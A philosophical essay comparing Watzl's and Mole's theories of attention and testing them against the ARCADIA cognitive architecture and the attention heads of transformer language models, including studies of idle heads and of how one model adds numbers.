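Silins doubts that the comparison with knowledge is fair. Knowledge is an everyday notion, but Watzl uses "priority" as a technical term. Someone who tidies a desk to avoid writing an important report is attending to the tidying, but they are not prioritising it in the ordinary sense, because they think the report matters more.

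Watzl offers two other ways to understand the term "priority". One is to describe what priority does for a creature that has it. The other is to start from conscious experience. People know what it is like for one thing to be at the centre of their experience and others at the edge, and according to Watzl this relation is at least part of what "priority" refers to. The same relation might hold unconsciously, just as there are ovals people can't see, although they can learn what an oval is from the ones they do see.

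*What attention is. The priority structure account* (Watzl, 2022) adds that psychologists did not introduce "attention" as a theoretical term, and that William James was right to say that everyone knows what it is. A reader who knows what attention is can think of priority as the order that changes when attention shifts. This is a reasonable way to teach someone the word "priority", but it does not help much in deciding whether an unfamiliar creature attends, because we would have to recognise its attention before we could identify its priorities. If we do not know what the creature's experience is like, or whether it has any, we can only go by what its states do.

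A related worry is that the theory excludes nothing. If a mind in which nothing stands out still has a priority order, a flat one, then it may seem that every possible mind has one. Watzl replies that a flat order is different from no order, just as finding all outcomes equally good, which is having flat preferences, is different from having no preferences, as may be true of an earthworm. In *How attention shapes consciousness*, Watzl adds that a creature can have attention only if it is *able* to have an uneven order.

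This keeps the theory from being trivial. It also means that to tell whether a creature has a flat order or no order, an observer has to know what other arrangements of its states the creature is capable of, as well as how they are arranged now.

### Two kinds of split attention

When the student follows the letter and the music together, two states are at the top of a single system. Answering a question from Paul Bello, who builds computer models of attention, Watzl says such states are connected only because both have priority over the same other states. The letter and the music are linked because both come before the worry about rent. Watzl thinks something similar happens when people track several moving objects at once. Watzl does not expect the top states to interfere with one another, since the same background supports them all.

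In the last row of the table, the student's states form two separate systems. No path of priority relations connects the letter to the music, so neither has priority over the other, and they are not equal in priority either. Watzl thinks a creature could be built this way but would be at a serious disadvantage, because attention would not coordinate its mind as a whole. Some researchers have proposed separate attention systems for sight and hearing, or for the two halves of the brain. Watzl replies that these systems communicate in at least some tasks, which suggests they are not really separate.

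Rapid switching differs from both cases because only one state is at the top at any moment. Mole has to say that a driver on the phone switches between the road and the conversation, whereas Watzl can allow both to be at the top of the order at the same time.

### Why the states must belong to the subject

Watzl's priority order ranks subject-level states, such as seeing, wanting and worrying. Early in vision, some groups of neurons detect edges. This helps a person see, but it is something the neurons do, so it is not part of the person's priority order. Watzl expects brain processing to reflect the order, but the order does not rank brain processes.

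This is partly because Watzl finds no single brain process that could be attention. As Silins explains, the usual candidates, including working memory and biased competition, sometimes occur without attention, and the processes that accompany it have little in common.

Another reason is that the theory explains what people attend to by what their mental states are about. A child in a castle at night hears the wind and takes it for a ghost. The child is attending to the wind, because the mental state with priority is hearing the wind. The activity of a few neurons does not by itself amount to hearing or seeing anything, so giving it priority would not explain what the child attends to.

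The requirement also excludes simple machines. An office printer may put urgent documents ahead of others, but the waiting documents are not mental states such as perceptions, desires or worries.

Watzl is inclined to think that a state belongs to the whole subject partly because it is in a single network of priority relations with the subject's other states. This is close to circular, because the priority relation holds only between subject-level states. Someone unsure whether a creature's states are subject-level can't settle the matter by looking for priority relations, because they would already need to know that the states are subject-level to recognise those relations. Watzl says "partly", so something else must also contribute, but the blog posts about the book do not say what.

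In *Consciousness is something you do*, Watzl says that a unified subject and a unified attention system go together, but he is neutral about which explains the other. Jennings, by contrast, holds that a subject, or self, directs attention, and that findings in neuroscience are evidence that such a subject exists.

Watzl applies the requirement to self-driving cars. When the book came out, Watzl thought that these cars probably did not attend, because their states were not genuinely psychological. Watzl thought that future cars might attend, but that exactly what they would need was a complex question.

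### Salience and executive control

Watzl holds that attending is an activity that is always going on, and that two kinds of force shape it. He uses this to explain why attention seems voluntary in some cases but not in others. People can't decide to want to eat a lump of mud, but they can decide to turn their attention to reasons for eating it. However, a beeping phone can take a person's attention against their will.

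The passive force is *salience*. On Watzl's account, to perceive something as salient is to perceive a command to give it priority. The active force is *executive control*, by which a person's deliberations, judgements, desires and intentions affect the order. In *Who needs a theory of attention?*, Watzl describes an imaginary friend, Jayden, whose attention is shaped by both forces. The suffering of others tends to draw Jayden's attention, while Jayden's own achievements are not very salient. Through daily practice, Jayden has also learned to ignore insults.

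Silins asks what happens when a person perceives a sound that fails to attract their attention. Watzl can reply that people do not obey every command. The student may hear the phone and keep reading, because the intention to finish the letter is stronger. But if salience is a command that can fail, something else must explain why it succeeds when it does.

Silins also doubts that people are *doing* anything when a sudden bang takes their attention, which seems more like having someone else move their arm. Watzl compares such cases to swimming in a strong current, where swimmers are still swimming even though they don't end up where they want to go. On this view, people are still active when they are distracted, which is why Watzl, unlike Mole, counts distraction as attention.

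Watzl holds that an activity is a process that the subject guides, even if the subject does not control it. A child's growth is a process but not an activity, and breathing is a borderline case. The bang takes a person's attention through their own perception of it as salient, which Watzl counts as guidance. But a bang can also make people jump, which also depends on their hearing it, and few would call the jump something they did. So guidance by perception does not seem to be enough for an activity, and Watzl needs some other difference between jumping at the bang and attending to it.

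None of this has to involve moving the body. In *Structuring embodied minds*, Bruineberg and Stone contrast theories that explain the active side of perception by bodily action with theories that explain it by mental action. Watzl explains it by mental action, as when people shift their visual attention without moving their eyes.

### What attention is for

Watzl objects to explaining attention by the brain's limited capacity, because animals with the smallest brains would then need attention most. The psychologist Gary Lupyan illustrates the point with an earthworm, which would need an enormous amount of attention to make sense of everything around it. Watzl thinks earthworms have no attention at all, because they always react to the same stimulus in the same way.

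A bumblebee is more flexible, since it distinguishes the colours of flowers more finely when it can expect a large reward of nectar for getting them right, and less finely when a spider is nearby. How it uses its eyesight therefore depends on both its needs and its surroundings. Watzl thinks that the simplest form of attention probably arose with insects, and suggests that insects may have perceptions and needs but no beliefs or desires. If so, attention does not require a very sophisticated mind.

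According to Watzl, the function of attention is to make this flexibility possible. Attention lets a creature respond from moment to moment to changes in the world and in itself, without changing its beliefs, its desires or the way it is built. For example, a walker who gets hungry may start to notice cafés, although the street and the walker's beliefs about it have not changed.

The earthworm example is not decisive, because someone who thinks that attention copes with limited capacity can reply that an earthworm's senses also take in very little, so its brain may never be overloaded. Watzl's argument about larger minds is stronger. Suppose that 90 percent of the cortex could be active at once instead of 10 percent, that working memory could hold 400 items instead of about four, or even that a mind had the processing power of all of Google's servers. Such a mind would still have to work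 out which of its information mattered now and which could wait. It would also have to keep the less urgent information available in case the situation changed, as it does for the bee when the spider starts to move.

Watzl thinks the small size of working memory is an advantage because it limits how many things can have top priority at once. This limit prevents them from interfering with one another, and setting priorities would be useless if everything had top priority.

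Wu uses the example of the two balls to make a similar point, but for Watzl attention is merely useful for action. Someone quietly contemplating an object has a priority order even if they don't use it.

### Three claims about consciousness

Watzl's theory of what attention is does not mention consciousness. Watzl also makes claims about how attention and consciousness are related, and a reader can accept some of these claims without accepting the others.

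Watzl claims that attention gives conscious experience a centre and a periphery. When someone listening to jazz concentrates on the saxophone, its sound is central, the piano is further out, and an itch may be further out still. Watzl holds that this is a difference in how the experience is organised, in addition to any difference in how things look or sound.

Attention affects how things look. The psychologist Marisa Carrasco and colleagues found that when people attend to a striped patch with 22 percent contrast, it looks as if it has 28 percent contrast. Watzl argues that such effects are too small and varied to explain what attending is like. They can also arise without attention. An engineer could turn up a saxophone's microphone until the saxophone sounded as loud as it does to someone concentrating on it, but hearing it at that volume while listening to something else is not like concentrating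 on it.

Silins replies that some details may be so fine that people can see them only by both looking straight at them and attending to them. No change to the object could then produce the same appearance without attention. This is a fair objection to the claim that such effects can always be reproduced, but the saxophone example may be enough for Watzl's purpose. Watzl also believes that conscious thought has a centre and a periphery, but this is less clear. Fortney (2018) finds in *The Centre and Periphery of Conscious Thought* that philosophers who examine their own thinking disagree about it.

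Watzl's second, stronger claim is that every conscious subject attends. On this view, every conscious experience, including those outside the focus of attention, is part of an order that the subject's attention maintains. Watzl argues that this one claim explains why a person's experiences at one time form a whole, why this whole is a point of view, and how people can know from the inside that they are conscious.

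The 2014 paper gives a more detailed argument, which starts from the premise that to be conscious is to have a point of view. Having a point of view means having experiences that stand in relations of foreground and background. Attention provides those relations, so every conscious subject must attend.

Watzl considers the step from points of view to foreground and background the most controversial. A critic might say that having a point of view just means that things appear to someone in a certain way. Watzl answers that a coin seen from an angle looks elliptical to anyone who stands in the same place, so its appearance doesn't make a point of view the subject's own. The subject's own contribution is the order that attention gives to experience.

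This argument does not fit well with flat orders, in which everything is equally central and there is no foreground or background. In the 2014 paper, Watzl wrote that a completely undifferentiated experience seems impossible because it would not give the subject a point of view. If an experience with a flat order is still a point of view, as Watzl's later comments imply, then a point of view doesn't require a foreground and a background. Watzl suggests that a person in this state may still be aware that something *could* have been more central. That might be true of an experienced meditator, but it seems a lot to require of every conscious creature.

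In *Attention, Consciousness, and Habitual Behavior*, Jennings (2020) rejects the second claim. Jennings agrees that conscious perception requires attention, but argues that some other forms of consciousness don't. One is "conscious entrainment", which occurs during habitual behaviour. An expert absorbed in a practised activity might be conscious in this way without attending to anything.

Watzl could reply in two ways. The first is that the expert's experiences and intentions concerning the activity have priority over everything else, so the expert is performing it attentively, as Watzl says of people absorbed in a game of football. This is plausible for a player who is following the game closely, but less so for someone whose body carries on from habit. The second is that the expert's order is flat, which still counts as attention. That reply makes the claim very hard to test. Experts can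 usually turn their attention to something if they need to, which shows that they are capable of an uneven order, but Jennings asks whether they are attending at the time. Watzl would need evidence of a flat order beyond the fact that the expert is conscious.

Watzl thinks that attention can probably occur without consciousness, because of experiments by the psychologist Robert Kentridge and colleagues. Their work includes a study of attention in blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage respond to things they report not seeing. If unconscious attention is real, some mental states can have priority over others without affecting what the person's experience is like.

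Watzl holds that consciousness requires attention, but not the reverse. In Watzl's view, evidence that a self-driving car was really attending would also be evidence that it was conscious, but not proof, because the car might be attending unconsciously.

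## ARCADIA, a program built around a focus of attention

A self-driving car is an unclear case partly because its engineers set out to make it drive, not attend. Paul Bello and Will Bridewell, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, designed their program ARCADIA to attend. ARCADIA is a cognitive architecture, a general framework in which researchers build working models of the human mind. It takes in video, picks out objects and carries out simple laboratory tasks. It is not a language model, and its focus of attention is unrelated to the attention layers of a transformer.

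### One cycle

*Incremental Object Perception in an Attention-Driven Cognitive Architecture* (Bridewell and Bello, 2015) describes three parts of ARCADIA. *Components* are small programs that each do one job, such as finding outlines in an image, and the rest of the system has no access to their inner workings. *Accessible content* is a shared store where components leave their results. The *focus of attention* is a single item from that store. The design draws heavily on Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once.

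Each cycle stands for about 25 milliseconds of human perception and goes as follows:

1. Every component receives the current focus and the accessible content. A few also receive the latest video frame.
2. The components all work at the same time. Some respond to any suitable input, while others do nothing unless the focus is something they can use.
3. The components put forward new items, such as a region of the image that may be an object, a description of an object, or a request to remember something.
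4. A priority list called the attentional strategy ranks these items, and the highest becomes the next focus. If several tie, the program picks one arbitrarily. Researchers write a strategy for each task.
5. The program sends the new focus to all the components and replaces the old accessible content. Anything that no memory component has kept is gone.

ARCADIA takes several cycles to see one object. A location must first come into focus. A component then binds the colour, size and other features at that location into a description of an object. This description must also come into focus before visual short-term memory, which holds four objects, can store it. If something interrupts the sequence, the program may never store the object.

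### Missing a change and missing a square

People often fail to notice that part of a picture has changed if a blank or patterned screen briefly interrupts their view. Bridewell and Bello reproduced this effect in ARCADIA with two coloured balls. The program had stored a record of one ball, but not yet the other, when a screen hid both. The second ball turned from red to green behind the screen, and the program reported no change because it had no record of a red ball there. It then stored a record of the green ball, and reported the change when that ball turned red again behind another screen. This was a single demonstration, with no human data for comparison.

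*Inattentional Blindness in a Coupled Perceptual–Cognitive System* (Bridewell and Bello, 2016) models an experiment by the psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock. They showed people a cross for a fifth of a second and asked which of its two lines was longer. On the third trial a black square appeared next to the cross, and about a quarter of the people did not see it. When people were asked only to look for other objects, nearly everyone saw the square.

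ARCADIA runs eight cycles in a fifth of a second. For this task the researchers added a component that suppresses everything away from the centre of the screen while the program compares the lines. They ran the model with this inhibitor switched off, with it stopping as soon as the comparison was done, and with it taking several cycles to stop. The table shows what was in focus in cycles two to seven.

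| Cycle | Comparing lines and looking for other objects (inhibitor off) | Comparing lines only (inhibitor stops quickly) | Comparing lines only (inhibitor stops slowly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Location of square | Location of cross | Location of cross |
| 3 | Description of square | Description of cross | Description of cross |
| 4 | Location of cross | Result of comparison | Result of comparison |
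| 5 | Description of cross | Request to remember result | Request to remember result |
| 6 | Result of comparison | Location of square | Location of cross |
| 7 | Request to remember result | Description of square | Description of cross |
| Square seen? | Yes | Yes | No |

According to the model, people have time to do the task and see the square, and those who miss it are slow to stop ignoring the edges. But the researchers chose the inhibitor's setting for each run, so the model doesn't predict that a quarter of people will miss the square rather than a tenth or a half.

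### Tracking several objects with one focus

In a comment on Watzl's 2017 blog post *Structures of the Mind*, Bello wrote that many of the central ideas in Watzl's book were also central to the laboratory's approach, but that the group had put considerable effort into resisting the idea of several foci at once. If every component received two items together, each would have to choose which one to work on, and something would then have to combine all the results, so attention would no longer integrate the system.

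In reply, Watzl cited the tracking of moving objects as a case in which several states share the top of the priority structure. In a tracking experiment, people watch many identical discs move. The experimenter marks a few discs at the start, and people have to identify those discs at the end.

ARCADIA can track several moving objects with one focus. In *Attentive and Pre-Attentive Processes in Multiple Object Tracking* (Bello, Bridewell and Wasylyshyn, 2016), the focus visits the marked discs one after another, and short-term memory stores each of them. On every cycle, whatever is in focus, a component called the object locator updates the position of each stored disc to the nearest place where there is now a disc. Over 240 runs with sixteen discs, accuracy fell from 82 percent at the slowest speed to 33 percent at the fastest. It was 87 percent when the discs stayed at least a full diameter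 apart, and 28 percent when they could collide. People also do worse when the discs are fast or crowded. But they do worse with more targets too, while this version of the program tracked four about as well as one.

Lovett, Bridewell and Bello gave the focus a larger role in *Goal-Directed Deployment of Attention in a Computational Model*. When a target comes close to another disc, the focus goes to it, and the program uses the target's recent path to predict where it will be after the two overlap. The researchers tested the model on an experiment by Luu and Howe, who had found that people track two targets better when the discs move in straight lines than when they keep changing direction, but had found no clear difference with four targets. ARCADIA showed the same pattern. With two targets, it scored 79.8 percent for straight paths and 68.9 percent for changing ones. With four, the scores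 were 75.3 and 72.4 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Predictable paths help less with four targets because several are often close to other discs at once, and the focus can go to only one of them at a time.

This is better evidence than the study of the square, because nobody set the program to succeed or fail on particular trials. It shows that tracking several objects doesn't require several foci, though people might still track them another way.

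It also suggests that Bello and Watzl disagree less than they seem to. Bello defines the focus as whatever the system broadcasts, while Watzl says a state has top priority if no other state ranks above it. ARCADIA's strategy puts all four stored discs ahead of the unmarked ones, and nothing in the earlier model ranks one stored disc above another, so Watzl could say that the four share top priority over the whole trial. Bello could still say that only one of them is in focus on any single cycle.

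The two theories do agree about fully separate systems, which Watzl thinks are possible in a built machine but would have drawbacks. Suppose ARCADIA had one focus for a camera and another for a microphone, with no shared store. The sound of a crash on the left could not then affect where the program looked.

### No agency without attention

To explain why a machine would need attention, the ARCADIA researchers Bello and Bridewell (2017) distinguish three degrees of control in *There Is No Agency Without Attention*. A thermostat responds in fixed ways. A thirsty deer that smells a bear can also respond to what might happen. A person can also think about a rule, decide whether to follow it, and stick to the decision. For example, someone hungry who has forgotten their wallet may want to take a sandwich from a shop counter, but remember that stealing is wrong and offer to pay later.

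According to Bello and Bridewell, this last kind of control requires attention, both to apply the rule to the sandwich and to keep temptation from undoing the decision. They support this with the case of Kenneth Parks, who drove to his in-laws' home and killed his mother-in-law while apparently asleep. A Canadian court acquitted him. Standard AI definitions of an intelligent agent don't distinguish Parks from someone who did the same things awake, so Bello and Bridewell conclude that the definitions leave something out.

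They may well be right, but the case does not show that Parks lacked attention. If attention is selection for action, he attended to the knife when he picked it out. He lacked the ability to consider what he was doing and stop. By its end, the article has narrowed the claim in its title to the claim that human-level agency requires *control* of attention, which fits the case better.

Bello and Bridewell also list six features they consider jointly sufficient for a rich capacity for attention. Such attention is limited and selective, can turn inward or outward, and can be captured or deliberately directed. It also favours some mental processing over the rest, brings processing together, and helps make information conscious. They say ARCADIA has the functions to meet all six, so by their standard it attends. The last feature is the most doubtful. In 2015 they had only assumed, "subject to revision",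 that accessible content corresponds to the information in consciousness. They also admit that their account of control presupposes a controlling agent, and that they have not explained what makes something such an agent.

Later projects have taken the approach beyond vision. *An Attention-Driven Computational Model of Human Causal Reasoning* (Bello, Lovett and colleagues, 2018) applied it to how people reason about causes. Bello (2023) reported on a system that takes in video of people breaking moral norms and recalls the events to judge who is to blame.

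### Are ARCADIA's items mental states?

Watzl does not say in the exchange with Bello whether ARCADIA attends, so one has to work this out from the theory's conditions.

ARCADIA has an order of priority with two levels, the focus and everything else. Its strategy ranks candidates for the next focus, but once it has picked one, the program broadcasts that item and leaves all the others equally available. Two levels are enough for Watzl's theory. The strategy is also more than a filter, since components can still use the items it passes over. ARCADIA has rough counterparts to Watzl's two forces as well. One component proposes whatever stands out in the image, and others propose whatever matters to the task.

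But an office printer also puts its documents in order, so the verdict depends on what is being ordered. ARCADIA's description of a square is more like a perception than a document in a print queue is. The program derives the description from an image, and the description can affect comparison, memory and report. It can also be wrong, as when the program loses a target and tracks the wrong disc. ARCADIA's division between components and accessible content also resembles Watzl's division between brain processes and states of the whole subject.

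The resemblance does not settle the matter, because accessible content also includes maps of which parts of the image stand out. In a person, such a map would belong to early vision, not to what the person sees or wants. An item can therefore be available to the whole program without being a state of a subject. ARCADIA also has nothing like a need. Nothing happens to it if it picks the wrong line, whereas a bumblebee that misjudges a flower goes without nectar. Watzl does not say that every subject must have needs, but the simplest creatures Watzl credits with attention have them.

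It is also unclear who regulates the order. The focus changes every few cycles, but the researchers write the strategy and the program never revises it. This alone would not rule out attention, since for Watzl a subject's perception can guide a shift that the subject did not choose, but this still requires a subject that perceives.

On Watzl's theory, then, ARCADIA probably has the structure of attention without attending. More levels of priority or a more sophisticated strategy would not change this, because the theory's most demanding requirement is that the items being ordered are states of a subject. Its requirements for the ordering itself are minimal. Watzl's account of what makes something a state of a subject is too incomplete for an engineer to work out from it what to add.

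### Are ARCADIA's components busy with something else?

Mole's theory raises a different difficulty. We must again judge whether ARCADIA attends by the theory's own conditions. The agent must understand its task and perform it in cognitive unison, which means that no resource useful for the task is busy with something else.

ARCADIA's components are always running, so one of them outlines the square while the program compares the lines of the cross. If outlining the square does not serve the comparison, none of the trials involves unison, even the one in which the program misses the square. This seems too strict, because the component finds the cross by outlining everything in the image, and outlining the square is part of that single activity, which serves the task.

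The component that binds features into objects is a better test, because it works on one location at a time. When the program only has to compare lines, this component works only on the cross until the comparison is finished, which is consistent with unison. When the program also has to look for other objects, the component works first on the square and then on the cross. Its work on each shape serves only one of the two tasks, so by Mole's rule neither task gets full attention.

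In a further condition, the program only had to report objects *other* than the cross. The researchers, following Mack and Rock, call this full attention. Yet the focus moved from the square to the cross and back, because another component biases it against staying in one place. Returning to the cross doesn't help with the task, so it counts as a lapse under Mole's theory.

None of these verdicts depends on the program having a focus. If the researchers removed the focus and had every component work on the cross in parallel, no resource would be busy with anything else, and the program would still have unison. Unison is easy for ARCADIA because it has hardly anything else to do, and easier still for a pocket calculator, which does nothing else while adding.

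The calculator is excluded because it does not understand adding, and so has no task in Mole's sense. ARCADIA does only a little better. It can compare crosses of different sizes, but it could not say which line was *thicker* until a researcher had written a new component. In the first tracking study, the researchers assume that ARCADIA has been told the targets will flash blue, and they carry out the instruction themselves by putting blue regions near the top of the strategy. The program is like the person who has memorised a proof and is lost when the question changes. *Selection, Engagement, & Enhancement*, a later framework from the same laboratory, includes a mechanism that tags each selected item as relevant or irrelevant to the current task. That would give a program some record of what its task requires, though tagging items is still far from coping with a new question.

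Mole's standard of understanding is low enough for infants and animals to meet, so it is not certain that ARCADIA fails it. A version that could take new instructions and use its existing components in new ways would have a much better claim to a task of its own. But its resources would count as cognitive in Mole's sense only if it had mental states.

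## A language model producing one word

ARCADIA's designers built a focus of attention into it. A transformer's attention layers compute many sets of weights, and there is no single place in the model where one item is in focus. The smallest complete piece of work a transformer does is a single forward pass, and whether it attends during that pass again depends on whether it meets Mole's and Watzl's conditions.

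### From scores to weights

In the ferry example, the model has to continue "The ferry left Dover and sailed to". Each attention layer contains several *heads*, which do the same kind of calculation in parallel with different parameters. To update the position holding the final "to", a head computes a list of numbers called a *query* from that position. It also computes a *key* and a *value* from every position in the text so far. A position's key helps determine how much that position contributes to the update, and its value is what it contributes.

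The head scores each position by comparing its key with the query. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the total by √*d*, where *d* is the length of the lists. If *s*ⱼ is the score of position *j*, its attention weight is

*w*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)]

where exp(*s*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *s*. Zhao and colleagues give the same calculation in matrix form.

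Suppose a head has only three words to draw on and gives "Dover" a score of 2, "ferry" 1 and "left" 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds up the results, and the layer uses the sum to update the numbers at "to".

Adding 100 to every score would leave the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The weights are therefore comparative, like priority in Watzl's theory. They are also never exactly zero, so even a low-ranked word like "left" contributes a little. In this respect, a head is more like a priority ordering than a filter.

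The resemblance to competition in the brain is weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a race, in which competitors run independently and the best result wins, from a struggle, in which competitors suppress one another. Biased competition involves a struggle. A head's calculation is closer to a race, because the score of "Dover" doesn't depend on the score of "ferry". The two words affect each other only at the end, when the head divides by the total.

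### One text, many orders

A second head can rank the same words differently. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that heads can specialise in different relations, such as the one between a subject and its verb, or between "it" and the noun it stands for. If one head responds mainly to places and another to vehicles, they might produce these weights:

| Word | First head: score | First head: weight | Second head: score | Second head: weight | Average weight |
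|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dover | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| ferry | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| left | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The first head ranks "Dover" highest and the second ranks "ferry" highest, and there is no more reason to treat one ranking as the model's own than the other. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 sets of attention weights for the final position alone.

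One could combine the two heads in the table by averaging their weights, which puts "ferry" first. But if a third head gives "left" a score of 2, "Dover" 1 and "ferry" 0, the three average weights are equal. A majority vote among the three heads produces a circle instead, because two heads put "Dover" ahead of "ferry", two put "ferry" ahead of "left", and two put "left" ahead of "Dover". Watzl's theory allows both flat and circular orders, so it gives no reason to prefer either method.

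A more basic problem is also that Watzl's priority order ranks mental states, such as seeing a word, whereas the weights rank positions in a text. Someone who thinks transformers have attention might reply that the value at each position carries information about the word there, so a head in effect ranks internal representations. That may be right, but the ranking would belong to one head and not to the model as a whole.

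Jennings (2020), in *The Philosophical Landscape on Attention*, makes a similar point about brains. Organisms are what attend, and an organism need not be influenced by what one of its neurons selects. Adding more neurons in a chain does not change this. A stack of attention layers is a long chain of selections, and on Jennings's view it would need more than length to count as attention.

### Heads that do almost nothing

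The token that a head selects may have little effect on the model's output. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which is often just a marker for the beginning of the text. The weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute must still put its weight somewhere. Engineers call a token that collects weight this way an attention sink. Its value vector is often close to zero, and when it is, the head's output is also close to zero.

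In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how common idle heads are in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They tried 12 ways of identifying such heads, such as by their weight on the first token or the size of their output. They then set the outputs of the selected heads to zero while the models answered multiple-choice exam questions. On average, they could zero out more than 12 percent of a model's heads and keep its accuracy within 1 percent of the original.

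In most models, the size of a head's output was the best guide to whether the head was inactive. Checking only the weight on the first token would have missed more than 7 percent of the inactive heads on average, since a head can also be inactive when it attends to several tokens with tiny values. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads again for every forward pass, because a head that is inactive on one text may be active on another. They cite earlier work in which the effect of silencing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub, a site for computer code.

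The same pattern appears in newer models. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the heads that put the most weight on the first token has little effect, especially in deeper layers. Some developers give each head an extra parameter to absorb its spare weight. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token was still the main sink in some heads with this parameter, and the final design leaves the parameter out. DeepSeek-V4 has such a parameter, but according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), its first token can still receive substantial weight.

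These findings rule out the simplest way of applying Watzl's theory to a transformer, which is to treat attention weight as priority. If that were right, a first token that contributes almost nothing to the output would have top priority in many heads. Multiplying the weight by the length of the value vector gives a better measure of influence. A first token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of length 0.01 contributes 0.009, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and a value of length 1 contributes 0.1, more than ten times as much.

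Idle heads also resemble Silins's film viewer, who gradually nods off without anything else taking priority over the film. Suppose that the first head in the table gets a sink parameter with a score of 4 and no value. The weights of "Dover", "ferry" and "left" fall to 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, and the rest goes to the sink. The three weights keep the same order and ratios, but the head's output falls to about a sixth of what it was. A purely comparative theory cannot distinguish the head with the sink from the head without it by how they rank the words. This need not be a problem for Watzl if heads are the wrong place to look for priority.

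### Could there be one order above the heads?

The best reply to the problem of many orderings is that all the heads might contribute to a single ordering at a higher level, just as many groups of neurons contribute to one person's priorities. This is possible because, at each position, every layer reads the same list of numbers and adds its own result to it, and the model's prediction depends on the final list.

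In a review of Mole's book, Watzl treats any one low-level process as at best part of attention. So even though individual heads have different orderings, that doesn't show that the whole model has none.

Models can also settle conflicts between words. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next verb should be "are", even though "cabinet" is singular and closer to the verb than "keys". Millière and Buckner report that modern language models are sensitive to this kind of grammatical structure. They also describe experiments in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, which made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. When a model correctly predicts "are", "keys" has in effect outranked "cabinet" in the model as a whole, regardless of how individual heads ranked the two words.

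One could therefore define a single order of influence by erasing each internal representation in turn and ranking the representations by how much the prediction changes. But almost anything with several inputs has such an order. A spreadsheet's estimate of a house price may depend more on floor area than on the age of the roof, but the spreadsheet does not attend to floor area. On Watzl's theory, an order of influence is a priority order only if it ranks the mental states of a subject, and whether a language model has mental states is a separate question.

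The stream is also less unified than the reply suggests, because each position has its own. In a pass over the whole sentence, the stream at "left" leads to a guess about the next word, although the text already contains that word. Only the stream at the final "to" produces the new token. Counting that stream alone would miss any information about the ferry that stays at earlier positions until a head in a later layer copies it to the final position.

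Watzl's theory also requires the subject to regulate the order. Later layers can strengthen or weaken the influence of what earlier layers wrote, so the order may change during a pass. But the text stays the same throughout, and the computation runs only once from the first layer to the last. If attention is for responding flexibly from moment to moment, as Watzl holds, the model has very little use for it in a single pass. So even a clear order above the heads would be weak evidence that the model attends during the pass.

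### Unison without effort

Mole's theory requires only that there is a task and that no resource useful for it is busy with something else. It does not require an order of any kind. If the model's task is to predict the next token, practically every operation serves that task, because developers first train the model's parameters to improve this prediction and the model does nothing else during a pass. The model would then display cognitive unison on every pass, however confusing the text, just as a pocket calculator does on every sum.

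Idle heads do not change this result, because Mole's condition only rules out irrelevant activity. A head that puts its weight on an empty first token is like a flautist who has stopped playing, rather than one playing a different tune. The unused guesses at earlier positions take nothing away from the final position, even if they might seem a better example of irrelevant activity, because the same parameters can work at all positions at once. If these guesses broke unison, the model would count as inattentive for a reason that has nothing to do with distraction.

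So unison seems too easy to achieve to be what attention is. Mole considered requiring some proportion of the resources to be at work, but that would not help much. A model with 12 percent of its heads idle still has 88 percent at work, and a machine that does only one thing will meet almost any such threshold.

The phrase "with understanding" in Mole's definition makes unison easier to achieve, though it looks like a more promising obstacle, because it shrinks the background set and leaves fewer resources that could be occupied with something else. If an agent had no cognitive resources, the set would be empty and the condition would be trivially met. The calculator fails only because, without understanding, it has no task in Mole's sense.

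Understanding therefore works as a threshold. A machine with slightly too little understanding has no task and cannot attend, but with slightly more it would attend almost perfectly. Mole might accept this, because he has argued that children attend readily. That is plausible for a child absorbed in a puzzle, but the child, unlike a machine that can only do one thing, could have been distracted.

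Mole could answer the objection by adding that an agent attends only if its resources *could* have been busy with something else. Watzl similarly holds that a creature can have attention only if it can have an uneven order of priority. The added condition would exclude simple machines even if they had some understanding. But we could then no longer tell from a single pass whether a model was attending, because we would also need to know what its resources do on other occasions.

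### Adding 36 and 59

An example helps in judging whether a model understands what it does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a copy of the model with parts replaced by units that are easier to interpret, followed the connections between the active units, and tested their account by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

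The researchers found two paths that worked in parallel. One estimated the answer at roughly 92. The other computed the last digit, adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 to get one ending in 5. Neither path was enough on its own, but together they gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

Mole's theory does not require a single process to do the adding. Members of an orchestra can be in unison although they move their hands in different ways, and the two paths can both serve one task although they compute different things. A priority order is harder to find here. The paths might share top priority, but there is some reason to doubt that they are states of the whole model. When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This suggests that the paths are more like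 processes in a person's brain than like thoughts the person has. The evidence is weak, though, because people can also be wrong about how they do mental arithmetic.

The model's description also matters for Mole's account of a task, because the understanding of addition that the model expressed in words did not guide its calculation. Mole requires an agent to be able to use what underlies its performance to deal with alternatives. The agent need not be able to explain its methods, since infants and animals can have tasks.

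Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence of this ability. Parts of the last-digit path were also active in texts with no explicit sum. For example, they helped the model predict the year of a journal article from the journal's volume number. The model was using the same arithmetic in a new setting, which a calculator cannot do unless someone enters the sum.

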